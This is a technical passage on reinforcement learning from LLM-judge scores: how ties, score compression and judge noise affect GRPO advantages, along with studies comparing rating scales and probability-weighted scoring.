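A uniform group contributes nothing to the policy's learning, but generating and judging its responses still takes compute. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026), a paper on training with noisy judges, used batches of 64 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 responses per update. If 16.8% of those groups were uniform, about 86 responses and 86 judge calls per update would have no effect on what the policy learned.

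That percentage comes from a simple model. Suppose the judge scores each response to a prompt independently, giving score k with probability p_k. Then

P(two responses tie) = Σ p_k²

P(a group of G responses is uniform) = Σ p_k^G

If the judge gives an 8 with probability 0.8, and a 7 or a 9 with probability 0.1 each, the tie rate is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66%. The chance of eight identical scores is almost exactly 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The table varies the probability of an 8 and splits the rest equally between 7 and 9.

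| Probability of an 8 | Tie rate | Uniform groups of 4 | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 44.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 66.0% | 41.0% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 81.5% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.95 | 90.4% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |

Larger groups are less often uniform, but their tie rate is the same, and each costs more to generate and judge.

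The 66% row is realistic, since Landesberg's judge gave the same score to 66.5% of response pairs within prompts. But a tie rate doesn't determine how many groups are uniform, so a developer has to count them directly. If the probability of a score of 8 is 0.65 on half of the prompts and 0.95 on the other half, the tie rate rises only to 69%, while the share of uniform groups of eight doubles to 35%.

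Uniform groups are also common when a program checks the answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, report a rate of 44% for groups of eight on a large set of maths problems. In that setting, a uniform group usually means that the problem is too easy or too hard for the policy. With a judge, it can also mean that responses of different quality received the same score.

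When all the responses in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero. If training also penalises drift from the starting model, that penalty still applies, so the group's only effect is to pull the policy back towards that model.

Some developers combine a judge's score with another reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to write plans that a second model executes, proves that a judge score has no effect on the ranking within a group if it is the same for every plan. The policy then learns only from whether the plans succeeded. The paper adds that this is approximately true when judge scores are nearly constant. The exception is a group in which every plan succeeds, because small differences in judge score are then the only differences left, and GRPO scales them up to give advantages as large as those from wide differences.

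### Groups in which only some responses tie

Tied responses get the same advantage, so the update can't favour the better one. Suppose a perfectly accurate judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, and the eight responses have true qualities from 7.4 to 8.6. Rounding can produce one 7, six 8s and one 9, as in the opening case.

| True quality | Advantage from true quality | Rating | Advantage from rating |
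|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | +1.60 | 9 | +2 |
| 8.4 | +1.07 | 8 | 0 |
| 8.2 | +0.53 | 8 | 0 |
| 8.0 (two responses) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.8 | −0.53 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.6 | −1.07 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.4 | −1.60 | 7 | −2 |

Rounding gives the responses at 8.4 and 7.6 the same advantage, 0, although they differ by 0.8 points. It gives the response at 8.6 an advantage of +2, although that response is only 0.2 points better than the one at 8.4. The two sets of advantages still have a correlation of 0.80, so the rounded scores retain a usable signal. If all eight qualities had fallen between 7.5 and 8.5, every score would have rounded to 8 and every advantage would have been zero.

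Ties can also cause training to reinforce flawed responses. If seven responses in a group score 8 and one scores 7, each response that scored 8 gets an advantage of +0.378. Training makes all seven more likely, even if one contains a factual error that didn't affect its score.

A difference between two styles of answer can affect training even if it doesn't appear in most groups' scores. If one style gets a 9 slightly more often than the other, its average advantage over many groups is higher, and the policy gradually shifts towards it. More groups won't help if the ratings never vary, for example if the judge gives both styles an 8 every time.

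### Compressed scores and the noise in them

Compression alone does no harm in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes it. But compression does harm when the scores contain noise that doesn't shrink with them. Suppose a judge's score equals c times the response's quality plus random noise, where a smaller c means more compression. Within the group, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, however much of their variation is noise. The share of the variance that reflects quality is c² / (c² + 0.25), which falls as c gets smaller.

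| Compression (c) | Share of variance due to quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 56% |

The last column assumes normal distributions and no rounding. The advantages look equally large in all four rows, so a developer can't tell from their size that they have become mostly noise.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give a one-point drop due to chance the same advantage as a real failure. In a group with seven scores of 8 and one of 7, the mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each 8 gets an advantage of +0.378 and the 7 gets −2.646. If the 7 were a 3, the mean would fall to 7.375 and the standard deviation would rise to 1.654, but the advantages would be the same.

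If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores one point lower, the eighth receives an advantage of −2.646. This is the largest penalty possible in a group of eight, since no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1) in size. If the judge had instead given eight different scores from 1 to 8, the worst response would have received only −1.53.

A judge may often give equally good responses different scores. If eight responses are equally good and the judge gives each an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 otherwise, 57% of such groups will contain both scores. Each of these groups changes the policy, and the change is entirely noise. Using greedy decoding for the judge would prevent only some of these errors.

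GRPO also gives noisy groups as much weight as informative ones, because the squared advantages in any group of eight whose scores aren't all equal add up to 8. Bay and Yearick derive the size of the update for groups whose responses are marked right or wrong, and their result holds for any group with only two distinct scores. The update points from the average lower-scoring response towards the average higher-scoring one, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the group size and k is the number of higher-scoring responses. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.331 when one response in eight scores differently from the rest, regardless of the gap between the two scores.

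Dividing by the standard deviation matters less for pass/fail rewards, because a pass and a fail always differ by the same amount. In a group of eight responses that includes both, the standard deviation lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. On a ten-point scale, the smallest standard deviation above zero is still 0.331 points. The largest is 4.5, when half of the responses get a 1 and half get a 10, so the factor can reach 13.6.

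*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found the same weakness in training models to recommend products. The reward depended on how many of up to 40 people had named an item. If only one response in a group named a rewarded item, that response got the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named the item.

Random noise partly cancels over many groups, but a judge's consistent biases don't. A slight preference for longer answers may be negligible when responses differ widely in quality. When scores bunch together, though, it can determine which response gets the higher score, and the policy will then learn to write longer answers.

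### Training without the division

The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean and stop there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right":

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation to address a question-level difficulty bias, rather than ties or narrow score ranges. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. In tests on maths problems, it kept incorrect answers from growing longer, but the tests combined both changes, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

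A third option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. The table shows, for each of the three methods, the advantage of one low-scoring response when the other seven in its group score 8.

| Method | Lone response scores 7 | Lone response scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Subtract the mean only, with ratings divided by 10 | −0.09 | −0.44 |
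| Divide by a batch-wide standard deviation, here 0.8 points | −1.09 | −5.47 |

Without the group-level division, the real failure counts five times as much as the slip. But Mishra and colleagues show that the update then shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards, so a judge that scores responses close together weakens the training signal even when it ranks every response correctly.

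Small advantages may not matter much by themselves. A developer can raise the learning rate, and Adam, the optimiser used in many of these experiments, already rescales updates based on the size of recent gradients. But neither helps if training also penalises drift from the starting model, because both enlarge the reward and the penalty together and leave the balance between them unchanged.

With such a penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved. For this objective, the best policy gives a response y the probability

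π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_start is the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and two responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. The best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁴, or about 55. If the judge compresses the gap from 0.4 to 0.04, it multiplies them by only 1.5. Compressing the rewards tenfold has the same effect as raising β tenfold.

Whether this matters in practice depends on β. Patel and colleagues used 0.001, at which even a gap of 0.04 would easily outweigh the penalty. With a stronger penalty, a developer who drops the division has to tune β to the typical spread of the judge's scores, and retune it if the spread changes during training.

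Proximal Policy Optimization handles ties a little differently because it subtracts a trained network's prediction instead of the group's mean. If the network predicts 7.8 and every response gets an 8, they all get an advantage of about +0.2. This equal push doesn't help distinguish better responses from worse ones. Mishra and colleagues show that subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, so these pushes cancel out over many samples. A tied group therefore adds some noise, whereas it would add nothing if the group's mean were subtracted. The network can also assign different advantages to different tokens, but it learns to do so from the same coarse ratings.

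Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally calculates the standard deviation over the whole batch. This keeps a nearly tied group from outweighing an informative one. But if the judge compresses its scores on every prompt, the batch-wide standard deviation also shrinks, and dividing by it still amplifies the noise.

### How noisy judges are within a group

Patel and colleagues measured the noise in a setting close to actual training. Qwen2.5 7B wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and Qwen3 30B rated each response sixteen times on a scale of 1 to 10, sampling at temperature 1. The rating prompt listed general requirements and qualities to consider but asked for only one number.

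They treated the sixteen rounds of ratings as sixteen judges and calculated how well these agreed, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. Each round ranks the eight responses. Adding up each response's ranks over all rounds gives eight totals. If every round produces the same ranking, the totals lie as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 0. Leaving aside a correction for ties,

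W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of rounds, n is the number of responses, and S is the sum of the totals' squared distances from their mean.

The median W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between the rankings from any two rounds. GRPO normally uses only one round, so by this measure about 40% of the variation in a single ranking was noise. Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, but they didn't test this.

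The study's prompt may exaggerate the noise because it told the judge to give the lowest score, 1, to any response that broke a requirement, such as the ban on false claims. A judge that detected a violation in only some rounds would give the same response a 1 in those rounds and high scores in the others. This probably explains the most extreme cases, in which one response's ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, nearly the maximum possible on this scale.

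Ties can also lower Kendall's W. Without a correction for ties, a judge that gave the same seven items an 8 and the same eighth item a 7 in all sixteen rounds would get a W of only 0.33, even though its scores never changed. If the calculation left out the correction, some of the apparent disagreement could come from ties.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train agents that plan trips and write research reports. They found that, in a single round, the judge's scores differed between responses to the same query about as much as its score for each response varied when it repeated the rating.

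The differences within a single round already include the noise, so if the noise is 90% as large as the observed spread, real differences account for only 19% of the variance. But the comparison covers a single query, so it can't show how common such groups are. Patel and colleagues' study covers 1,000 prompts, which makes it better evidence of a typical noise level, at least for their judge.

*ArenaRL* argues that the problem, which it calls "discriminative collapse", grows as training succeeds. As the policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The noise in the scores remains, and may increase, because the judge has little basis for choosing among good answers. GRPO then divides by a smaller standard deviation, so noise dominates the updates and performance stalls or declines.

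The arithmetic supports this, since halving the real differences between responses has the same effect as halving c in the table above. When responses have truly converged, there is also less left to learn, so the main danger is that random updates undo earlier progress. It is plausible that the balance of signal and noise worsens over training, but neither study tracked it through a training run. Patel and colleagues measured a policy before training it, and the example in *ArenaRL* shows only one moment.

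### What training runs show about the division

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested whether removing the division by the standard deviation helps on open-ended tasks. It compared standard GRPO with a run that subtracted the mean and multiplied the result by 6. The run without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. The paper attributes this to the division, which gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. However, the fixed factor also makes updates larger than standard GRPO's in any group with a standard deviation above 0.17, so some of the faster improvement may come from larger steps.

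*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training methods for reasoning tasks, also found that leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable when nearly all rewards were the same.

Patel and colleagues, however, found that GRPO did better on average over three benchmarks than MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. GRPO scored 46.9% to MaxRL's 44.5% with one policy, and 44.2% to 43.8% with another. The judge was the same Qwen3 30B whose ratings had agreed so poorly. MaxRL did worse even though it keeps most of the difference between a minor error and a failure. With ratings near 8, the mean changes little from group to group, so a lone 7 among 8s gets an advantage of −0.11 and a lone 3 gets −0.59.

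In the recommendation study, a run that combined fractional rewards with division by each group's standard deviation diverged after about 850 steps. A similar setup with an added length control trained normally on another model, and dividing within groups improved the results. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* concludes that its proof describes a worst case, not a typical one. The amplification is mathematically certain, but the damage it does seems to depend on the model, the reward and the rest of the training setup.

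GRPO can still learn from noisy ratings. Patel and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 7B, and the resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.9% against the starting model. Its reward crashed about 60% of the way through training, however, while runs with ODRPO, their own advantage formula, stayed stable. They attribute the crash to policy collapse, but one crash isn't enough to establish that judge noise caused it.

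### Whether any training run isolates the harm of ties

Gunjal and colleagues' Direct-Likert is the best-known baseline with a plain 1–10 judge. GPT-4o-mini rated each response without a reference answer or checklist, and they trained Qwen2.5 7B on these ratings with GRPO for 300 steps.

In one experiment, policies were trained on part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it. The policy trained with a judge's plain ratings scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving the judge a checklist written for each prompt raised it to 35.9%.

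All three judges gave a single whole number from 1 to 10, so the coarseness of the scale doesn't by itself explain the low score. The better judges had more information about what a good answer should contain, which may have reduced ties as well as mistakes. The study didn't separate the two. Its test of the judges counts how often the better of two responses got the higher score, so a tie and a wrong order both count as failures.

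Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the comparison with four judges:

| Judge | Policy trained with plain ratings | Policy trained with checklist-guided ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The gap ranges from 0.1 to 4.7 points. If ties were the main weakness of plain ratings, this variation would be hard to interpret without knowing how often each judge gave tied scores.

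Another of their methods gives some evidence that reward resolution is not the main limit. The judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results, which can take many more values than a ten-point scale. Yet the best results overall came from having the judge read the checklist and give one rating. The weights were set by hand, though, and poor weights could have cancelled any benefit from finer rewards.

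*ArenaRL* also trained policies on pointwise scores. With these scores, GRPO left the average win rate on its travel-planning benchmark unchanged at 16.4% and raised the average score on writing tasks only from 72.2 to 73.6. Training with tournaments between responses raised them to 41.8% and 80.3. Discriminative collapse would predict this gap, but on the agent tasks the tournament judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge received only the final answer.

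The results for research reports suggest that ties weren't the only problem. After GRPO training, the share of attempts that produced a valid report fell from 32% to 17%. Ties between similar responses can't easily explain this decline, because any judge should be able to tell a missing report from a finished one.

A cleaner experiment would train one policy on a judge's fine-grained scores and another on the same scores rounded until most pairs tie, with everything else unchanged. A third run with random noise added to the fine-grained scores would show whether ties or noise do more damage. None of these studies made that comparison. The closest is a test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, who changed the verdicts in checklist-style grading from true/false to a score from 0 to 10 and kept the other training settings fixed.

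## Rating on a longer scale

The simplest remedy for ties is to offer the judge more scores. The developer only has to edit the prompt, but the change helps only if the judge uses the new scores. Dividing 1 by a judge's tie rate gives the number of equally used scores that would produce the same tie rate. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B's tie rate of 42.5% corresponds to 2.4 scores. When Girrbach and colleagues had it rate the same responses from 1 to 10, the tie rate fell to 27.1%, which corresponds to 3.7 scores, a gain of about 1.3 from the five added to the scale.

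### From five points to ten

On the longer scale, Llama 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 61.2% of pairs, up from 50.1%. It also scored the rejected response higher more often, in 11.7% of pairs, up from 7.4%. About 72% of the net increase in untied pairs therefore agreed with GPT-4's preference.

All twelve judges produced fewer ties, more right orderings and more wrong ones. Their average tie rate fell from 53% to 36%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

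| Judge | Ties | Right order | Wrong order | Share of additional orderings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | −15.4 | +11.1 | +4.3 | 72% |
| Selene 70B | −9.8 | +6.4 | +3.4 | 65% |
| GLM4 32B | −7.9 | +4.8 | +3.1 | 61% |
| Phi-4 14B | −22.5 | +13.3 | +9.2 | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | −16.2 | +9.0 | +7.2 | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | −23.5 | +12.7 | +10.8 | 54% |
| Llama 8B | −19.9 | +10.1 | +9.8 | 51% |
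| Selene 8B | −13.9 | +6.9 | +7.0 | 50% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | −35.2 | +17.4 | +17.8 | 49% |
| Prometheus 7B | −29.6 | +14.0 | +15.6 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | −7.6 | +3.2 | +4.4 | 42% |
| ExaOne3.5 32B | −9.4 | +3.8 | +5.6 | 40% |

Breaking ties at random would make half of the additional orderings right. The judges averaged 53%, and for five of the twelve, wrong orderings increased more than right ones. InternLM2.5 had the largest drop in ties, from 69% to 34%, but its accuracy did not improve.

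Some of the additional orderings must be noise, because even random ratings tie less often on a longer scale. The ten-point prompt may also have confused the judges, because as printed it describes ten scores but twice specifies a whole number between 1 and 5. Many average ratings were above 8, so the judges mostly followed the descriptions.

The longer scale did somewhat better in the study's other tests. Over ten sets of preference pairs, with ties broken at random, six judges were on average two or three percentage points more accurate on a ten-point scale than on a five-point scale. In a test closer to best-of-N selection, each judge scored responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and Girrbach and colleagues compared the resulting order with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini. With ten points instead of five, the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.40 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.35 to 0.38 for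 Phi-4. It stayed the same for Llama 70B and Prometheus and fell from 0.42 to 0.40 for Selene.

### From nine points to ninety-nine

Wang and colleagues tested a much larger change, from a 1–9 scale to a 1–99 scale. They used the judge's most likely rating, given either directly or after a short explanation. For accuracy, a tie counts as half right.

| Judge and benchmark | Explanation first | Ties, 9 points | Ties, 99 points | Accuracy, 9 points | Accuracy, 99 points |
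|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | No | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | Yes | 13% | 9% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | No | 21% | 22% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Yes | 13% | 8% | 81.9% | 83.8% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | No | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | Yes | 27% | 18% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 8B, MT-Bench | No | 45% | 26% | 71.9% | 75.1% |
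| Llama 8B, MT-Bench | Yes | 25% | 14% | 74.9% | 77.3% |

When the judges gave an explanation first, the 99-point scale reduced ties and raised accuracy in all four cases. Without an explanation, it raised accuracy in only one case, and GPT-4o tied slightly more often than on the shorter scale. Llama 8B's ties on RewardBench fell by 11 points but its accuracy did not improve, so about as many of the newly separated pairs were wrong as right.

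GPT-4o's extra ties probably come from its tendency to choose round numbers. On the 99-point scale, even after an explanation, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2% each. The 19 multiples of five therefore received about two-thirds of the total probability. If a judge's probabilities centre on 83 for one response and 87 for another, its most likely rating for both may still be 85. A judge that concentrates its ratings on a few such numbers can end up using fewer distinct scores than it does on a nine-point scale.

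Wang and colleagues also prove that the most likely rating can be unreliable on a fine scale even without this preference. If the judge's underlying opinion is a smooth probability curve and the scale divides it into ever narrower steps, the median rating stays within a fixed error of the curve's median, but the most likely rating may be far from the curve's peak. The judge's probabilities still contained finer information, because GPT-4o's ties on RewardBench fell from 20% to 3% when Wang and colleagues used probability-weighted scores rounded to whole numbers.

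### Resolution against repeatability

A coarse scale hides much of the variation in a judge's underlying rating from one run to the next. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale, one response is half a point better than another, and the judge rounds each rating to the nearest available score. The table covers steps of 2 points (roughly a five-point scale), 1 point and 0.1 points (roughly a hundred-point scale), averaged over the possible positions of the boundaries between scores.

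| Step between scores | Same response gets the same score twice | The two responses tie | Better one scores higher | Worse one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The judge almost never repeats an exact score on the finest scale, although its ratings are no noisier than on the coarser ones. Accuracy, with ties counted as half right, rises from 62% to 70% to 76% as the scale gets finer. So a low rate of exact repeats is not in itself a reason to reject a long scale.

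A longer scale has a drawback when the responses are equally good. With steps of 2, about 30% of groups of eight equally good responses would be uniform, and GRPO would learn nothing from them, as it should. With steps of 1, only 2–3% would be uniform, and with steps of 0.1 almost none. The remaining groups would add only noise to training. A longer scale therefore helps most when the policy's responses differ in quality, and may do harm once they have converged.

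These figures hold only if the judge uses every available score. Real judges gain much less from a longer scale, as the change from five points to ten showed.

### Which scale length agrees best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 for *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. The items came from six benchmarks covering chat, summaries, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness and sentence similarity. They compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher or if the two sets rank the items differently.

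Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale was best on four of the six benchmarks, but on MT-Bench, the one closest to ordinary chat, 0–10 was best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100). Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so the per-benchmark results are uncertain. The best scale also varied by judge. The 0–100 scale gave Mistral 7B its highest agreement with the students and DeepSeek V3.2 its lowest.

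This is weak evidence about ties. The instructions allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5, and the study tested the range of the scale more than the number of possible scores. It also penalised judges for being consistently harsh or generous, which doesn't affect GRPO, and it pooled items from unrelated tasks instead of comparing responses to one prompt.

The study shows that changing the scale can change a judge's assessments as well as the units. Li and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them across the three scales. Average agreement was about 0.95 on toxicity but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B reached 0.48. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement would have appeared even between two runs on the same scale.

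Some developers have concluded that a very short scale is enough. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a paper on answering questions about meetings, uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2. It cites ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark whose developers compared GPT-4's ten-point ratings with human scores and found only three distinct groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Merging scores that mean the same thing has little effect on measurements of average performance. A three-point scale would be risky for training, because most responses from a competent policy would probably fall in the top group and tie. But if GPT-4's distinctions between 6 and 10 carried no information, keeping them would only replace those ties with noise.

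*RECITE* (2026), which studies revisions to the eligibility criteria for clinical trials, seems to give limited support for a longer scale. Agreement between its GPT-4o judge and experts was 0.694 on a 0–4 scale and 0.292 on yes-or-no verdicts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance. The two figures are hard to compare because they use different formulas, and only the one for the 0–4 scale gives partial credit for near misses. The yes-or-no figure was also very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.286.

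### More points or better descriptions

Choi and colleagues compared longer scales with more detailed instructions by having the same seven judges rate how natural, coherent and engaging chat replies were, one criterion at a time. They then calculated the reliability of their model's quality estimates, which is the share of the variation that doesn't come from uncertainty. The averages below cover the 21 combinations of judge and criterion.

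| Prompt | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.80 |
| 3 points, more detailed instructions | 0.79 |
| 5 points | 0.93 |
| 7 points | 0.93 |

Going from a three-point scale to a five-point scale helped every judge on every criterion, while going from five points to seven raised reliability in 13 cases and lowered it in six. More detailed instructions usually made the judges less sensitive to typos and rewording, but didn't help them distinguish between replies.

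Part of the gain from extra points comes from the method itself. A five-point rating can locate a reply more precisely than a three-point rating, so the estimates become more certain whether or not the judge is right.

The detailed instructions in this test differ slightly from a description for each score. Girrbach and colleagues described every score on both of their scales, and their judges still tied 23–48% of pairs on the ten-point scale. Descriptions therefore don't prevent ties, but we would need a run on the same scale without them to tell whether they make ties less common.

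### Training with finer verdicts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer verdicts in checklist-style grading produce better policies. The judge assessed each criterion in a separate call, giving a true/false verdict in one version and a whole number from 0 (no match) to 10 (fully satisfied) in the other. In both versions, the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts.

They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt to train two small policies, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B, on either medical or science questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5 3B or the stronger GPT-OSS 20B, making eight settings in total. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B graded each trained policy on two tests. The table gives scores out of 100 after training on true/false verdicts and on 0–10 ratings.

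| Policy and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, weaker judge | 14.0 → 13.9 | 26.6 → 25.5 | 37.1 → 40.0 | 30.2 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stronger judge | 15.8 → 16.4 | 28.0 → 28.5 | 38.3 → 40.2 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, weaker judge | 26.0 → 25.2 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 51.6 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, stronger judge | 26.1 → 26.9 | 32.1 → 32.6 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 52.2 → 52.0 |

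Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. They led to higher test scores in 10 of the 16 comparisons, seven of eight with the stronger judge and three of eight with the weaker one. The average gain with the stronger judge was 1.1 points. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Only five were larger than the two standard deviations combined, and four of those favoured ratings.

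The prompts also differed in the order of answer and explanation, which could affect the result. As printed, the true/false prompt asks for an explanation and then the verdict, while the rating prompt asks for the score first. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on true/false verdicts given before the explanation, which makes a fairer comparison. Policies trained on ratings still did better than these in seven of eight tests with the stronger judge, but they did worse in all eight with the weaker one. A longer scale seems to help only when the judge is good enough to use it.

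Fewer ties may not be the reason longer scales help. With the weaker judge, moving the true/false verdict ahead of the explanation raised the tie rate in all four settings, yet the resulting policies scored higher on all eight tests. With the stronger judge, leaving out the explanation in one medical setting raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% and the share of uniform groups from 6.2% to 38.8%, but the test scores hardly changed (26.1 to 26.2 and 32.1 to 32.3). These tie rates come from one run per setting, and the prompt changes may have affected the judge in other ways. Even so, the results make it hard to treat the tie rate as a measure of how much a policy will learn.

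The results apply to holistic ratings only by analogy. In the standard true/false runs, only 26–38% of pairs tied and 3–8% of groups were uniform. A judge that gives one overall rating often produces more ties, so a longer scale could help more. But the judge may leave most of the new scores unused, whereas adding up several ratings produces fine differences even if each rating is coarse.

Ratings did not consistently make the judges more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' outputs with the consensus of three stronger models. With the weaker judge, ratings were more accurate than true/false verdicts in three of four settings. With the stronger judge, they were less accurate in all four, even though they usually produced the better policy. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating one point away from the consensus still received 90% credit, while a wrong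 true/false verdict received none.

Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but the same scoring rule counts a 7 followed by an 8 as 90% agreement. This result therefore doesn't contradict the trade-off between resolution and repeatability, which concerns exact matches.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training test with a larger policy, Qwen2.5 7B, and a judge of the same size. Ratings did better on three of the four tests, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and worse on the fourth by 1.0. Each score is the best from any point in training, with no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

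## Weighting scores by the judge's token probabilities

Instead of lengthening the scale, a developer can keep it short and read the judge's probability for every rating on it, including the ones it didn't choose. The probability-weighted score is

S = Σ k · p(k)

where k runs over the ratings on the scale and p(k) is the judge's probability for each. A response with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% on the ratings 7, 8 and 9 scores 8.2, and one with 35%, 60% and 5% scores 7.7, although greedy decoding gives both an 8. Unlike ratings drawn at random, weighted scores put the two responses in the same order every time, apart from small computational variations.

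### Computing the score

The judge is prompted to give only a rating, so that the rating comes first in its reply. The scoring program reads the probabilities of the rating tokens, normalizes them to sum to 1, and uses them as weights to average the ratings. With open models, Wang and colleagues wrote the opening words of the reply so that the next token was the rating. When the reply had no fixed format, they used the last position where rating tokens held more than half of the probability. If no position qualified, they gave the response the lowest score. In training, that fallback would penalize a good response for the judge's formatting, so calling the judge again would be safer.

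Dividing by the total probability of the rating tokens matters because a judge always gives some probability to other tokens, such as a space or the first word of a sentence. If those other tokens hold 20% of the probability and the ratings average 8, the weighted sum before division is 6.4. Two equally good responses could then get different rewards because the judge was more likely to begin its reply with a word when scoring one of them.

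G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring generated text with GPT-4, already used a weighted average of this kind. Harrison Lee and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), which replaces human feedback with feedback from a language model. According to Wang and colleagues, both works noted the benefits of the average, but neither compared it with using the most likely rating.

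*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticises G-Eval for not dividing by the sum of the probabilities. However, its own formula, as printed, takes the exponential of each probability before dividing. Applied literally to a 1–100 scale, this would turn a score of 90 with probability 1 into 51.2, and a score of 10 with probability 1 into 49.8. Dividing the original probabilities by their sum avoids this.

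### How much accuracy improves

Wang and colleagues compared the weighted score with the most likely rating for GPT-4o and three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested pointwise ratings and two kinds of pairwise judgment on MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench, with and without the judge first writing a short explanation. The weighted score was more accurate in 92 of the 120 cases. For pointwise ratings on a 1–9 scale, it was more accurate in 19 of 20 cases without an explanation and 14 of 20 with one. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench for these ratings, with a tie counted as half right.

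| Judge | Explanation first, likeliest | Explanation first, weighted | Rating only, likeliest | Rating only, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

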